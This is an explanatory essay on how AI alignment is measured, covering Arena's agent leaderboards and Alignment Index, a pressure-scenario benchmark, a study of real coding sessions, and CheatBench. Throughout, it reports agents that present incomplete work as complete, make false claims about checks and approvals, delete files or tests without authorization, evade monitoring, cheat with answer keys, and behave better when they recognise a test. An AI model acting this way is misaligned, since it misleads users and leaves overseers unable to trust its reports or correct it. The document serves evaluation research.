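Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably due to the models rather than to differences between the users who would choose each one.

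For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model does than a baseline, which is usually the average of all models with equal weight:

effect of model *m* = Y_m − (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_M)/M

Here Y_m is the average outcome in the sessions assigned to model *m*, and M is the number of models. If three models succeed in 72%, 66% and 60% of tasks, their effects are +6, 0 and −6 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight. In the June version, it averaged the effects across the five signals. On Arena's (2026) leaderboard of 13 August, Claude Opus 5 had a net improvement of 12.19%.

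These effects are relative, like Arena scores. If a fourth model that succeeds at half its tasks joined the three in the example, the average would fall from 66% to 62%, and the best model's effect would rise from +6 to +10 without any change in its behaviour. A positive effect therefore doesn't show that a model meets any standard of safety.

The causal method also doesn't change what the signals measure. It can show that a model causes more users to click "approve", but users may approve work they haven't checked. Coding sessions produced about 1,000 lines of code on average, far more than most people will read before clicking. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". An agent that bluffs well could score higher on confirmed success and praise. It might also look more steerable, because users would correct it only when they noticed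 the bluff.

Some of the signals are still relevant to alignment. An agent that accepts correction is easier to control, and Arena found that agents rarely held their position after pushing back against users. Other signals, such as recovering from errors and calling the right tools, mostly reflect competence.

On 18 November 2026 Arena revised its signals and introduced Agent Arena Index. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated four days later, lists task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and Bash reliability, and gives scores on a scale that runs to about 1,500 instead of percentages. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 1,487 points, 158 more than Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Sonnet led by eight points on task completion, so Fable's overall lead must depend on the other signals and how Arena combines them. A reader who mainly wants finished work might weigh the signals differently.

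Arena now has a separate agent leaderboard for alignment, which is sensible because an agent that completes more tasks may also overstep what the user authorized more often.

### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 as a measure of how well models act in line with human intent. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and covers unauthorized action, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena's examples include deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. Arena published the index on the day it announced a $200 million investment, so it had a commercial reason to present the measure as important.

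These failures are much closer to what people mean by misalignment than a lost vote is. Suppose the tenant gave an agent access to her email and asked it to help recover her deposit. Sending her landlord a legal threat without asking her would be an unauthorized action. Telling her it had checked the local housing code when it had never opened it would be deceptive completion. She might have approved of the agent's work in both cases.

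GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was also in the top ten on Arena's text leaderboard for 5–11 October, where it came second to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The top ten included no model from OpenAI or xAI, which makes Grok. This may be partly because chats and agent tasks require different abilities, and new models need time to collect votes. But anyone who used the text top ten to find the best-aligned agents would have missed two of the three that Arena singled out.

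Independent research confirms that the failures are real. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour. Some agents merged changes without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. In the public part of the data, Zhang found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%.

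Failures this rare are hard to count accurately. Having people closely read 90,000 sessions would cost too much, so an index of this size has to rely heavily on automatic labelling. Suppose a model truly fails in 2% of 10,000 sessions, and an automatic judge catches 80% of the failures but also wrongly flags 2% of the good sessions. It will flag 160 real failures and 196 good sessions, for an apparent failure rate of about 3.6%. A model that truly fails half as often will have an apparent rate of about 2.8%, so the index would make the two look fairly similar.

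False alarms may also be more common for some models than others, because an agent that writes a detailed report makes more claims that the judge could misread. To validate the labels, people would need to read a random sample of sessions from each model, including some the judge passed, and check the agents' claims against the record of their actions.

Chance also affects the scores. If Arena divided the sessions equally, each model would have about 3,300. A measured failure rate of 2% would then have a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it reliably from a rate of 1.7%. Large differences between models would be much more trustworthy than the exact order at the top.

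Arena also has to combine three failure rates into one score, which requires judging how serious each failure is. Suppose one agent deletes files without permission in 1% of sessions and makes false claims about its work in 3%, while another agent has the opposite rates. Averaging these two rates equally would give both agents 2%, but someone without a backup should prefer the first.

Deciding which failures count as misalignment is also difficult. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes ordinary errors, in which a model accidentally gives false information, from cases in which it conceals something or breaks an instruction to achieve a goal. An agent that falsely claims to have run a check may have lost track of what it did in a long session, or it may be concealing that it skipped the check. The user is misled either way, but the developer would have to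 improve the agent's memory to fix the first problem and change its training to fix the second.

This makes it harder to interpret one of Arena's main findings, that alignment is improving across generations of models. Newer models are also more capable and probably make fewer accidental errors. Ren and colleagues' test would help explain the improvement. If the index rose and fell with capability, the improvement might mostly reflect competence. If models of similar capability had very different scores, the index would also be measuring something else.

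### Scenarios designed to create pressure

Unlike Arena, Petrova and Burden wrote their test scenarios themselves. Their benchmark, which Prolific published in February 2026, has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The scenarios fall into six categories: honesty (217), safety (104), non-manipulation (239), robustness to attack (75), corrigibility, or acceptance of human correction and control (103), and scheming (166).

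Each scenario makes it harder in some way for the model to behave well. In one, a user presents a business plan whose finances don't work and then mentions experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism instead of deferring to the user's claimed authority without new evidence. Many scenarios continue only if the model's first reply shows some weakness, and the simulated user then applies more pressure. Others give the model simulated tools or conflicting instructions.

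Two AI systems helped generate some of the scenarios, and people reviewed all the machine-written ones. The researchers wrote others by hand, based on documented incidents and their experience of trying to make models misbehave. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the conversations from 1 to 5, using a list of good and bad behaviours for each scenario, and a score of 4 or more was a pass.

| Model | Rank of 24 | Scenarios passed |
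|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 90.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 2 | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 87.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4 | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 6 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 62.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24 | 42.8% |

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are evidence against equating preference with alignment, because they show that a chatbot can be very popular and still handle pressure badly. The model ranked first in HUMAINE, Prolific's own study of human preferences, and shared first place on Arena in October 2025. But it failed more than a third of the scenarios here and did much worse than Claude 4 Sonnet, which was released at about the same time. One model is not enough to establish how the rankings relate overall.

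People validated two parts of the method. In the first study, 100 participants rated 100 scenarios for realism, with five raters per scenario. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5. The plausibility rating was lower, at 3.86, because some scenarios are deliberate attacks that ordinary users would rarely attempt.

In the second study, 50 participants scored 50 conversations, again with five raters for each. Their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84 and were within one point of them 84% of the time. When Petrova and Burden sorted the scores into passes, borderline cases and failures, the participants and the judge agreed 70% of the time. This is good support for the overall ranking, but 50 conversations are a tiny sample of the nearly 22,000 that 24 models would produce in 904 scenarios. With little more than one conversation on average for each of the 37 behaviours, the sample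 is also too small to show whether the judge is accurate about each one.

People and the judge often disagreed about the reasons for a score. Petrova and Burden measured this with F1, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. F1 was 0.69 for the good behaviours and 0.11 for the bad ones. The judge could tell fairly well that something had gone wrong, but people usually identified different faults. Arena's Alignment Index counts specific faults, so it depends on agreement about which faults occurred, and that agreement was the weakest here.

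The judge was also one of the two highest-scoring models, both made by Anthropic. Petrova and Burden report that it showed negligible favouritism towards Claude models. A judge from another developer would still be a useful check, because Anthropic's models may share a standard of good behaviour that other raters would dispute.

Petrova and Burden found that models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which they interpret as a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence in people. The exception was self-preservation, where models with higher scores tended to score lower on alignment overall. The 24 models came from only nine developers, and the common factor could also reflect how those developers work. If a company trains its models carefully for honesty and for safety, its models will do well on both, even if the two qualities are largely unrelated.

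Capability is another possible explanation. Among Alibaba's four Qwen models, larger ones passed more scenarios, from 52.7% for the smallest to 65.6% for the largest. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini Pro did better than older ones. But Mistral Large 3 came last, behind the company's small and medium models.

### What natural use and designed tests can find

Unlike designed scenarios, sessions with real users show how often failures happen in practice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 10% of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, but this doesn't measure how often it misbehaves in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose situations in which models were likely to fail. Real sessions can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as claiming approval from a reviewing agent.

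However, real sessions seldom contain the situations that matter most. If a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it in 3,300 sessions is about 3%. Few users will threaten to shut an agent down or give it an opportunity to sabotage research, so an agent can have an excellent record in ordinary use without anyone learning how it would respond. Designed tests can create these situations repeatedly for every model.

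Tests can also give models opportunities to cheat, which may explain why Grok's results seem contradictory. CheatBench, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as using a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, while Gemini had 75% and Grok 78%. Yet Grok 4.7 was among the leaders of Arena's Alignment Index. IT Brew does not say which version of Grok was tested, so the two results may come from different models. Alternatively, Grok may behave well on most real tasks but cheat when an easy shortcut is available.

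Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both measures. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this is better evidence of good conduct than a high score on either alone. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating, so the result also depends on how a company sets up its agent.

Models may behave better in a designed test because they recognise that it is a test. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the cybersecurity challenge, found that models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when it asked them to. This doesn't show that they notice without being asked, or that they change their behaviour if they do. But it means a model may behave well only because it recognised the test, so a pass is less informative than a failure, which shows that the model can cheat. The same doubt applies to the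 institute's reassuring finding of no sabotage when it tested whether models would undermine safety research.

The Transluce study used sessions from people doing real work, partly to avoid this problem, according to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. But the models in that study worked on different, non-random sets of sessions, so the researchers warn against comparing them. Agent Arena assigns models at random, so an alignment index based on it can compare them more fairly.

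Researchers could also use each method to check the other. They could take a real session in which an agent deleted files without permission, recreate the situation for 27 models, and see whether the models that fail most often in the recreation also take unauthorized actions most often in ordinary use. If so, the designed test would have predicted real behaviour. Arena could then compare these results with its votes to see whether the models users prefer are any less likely to delete the files.
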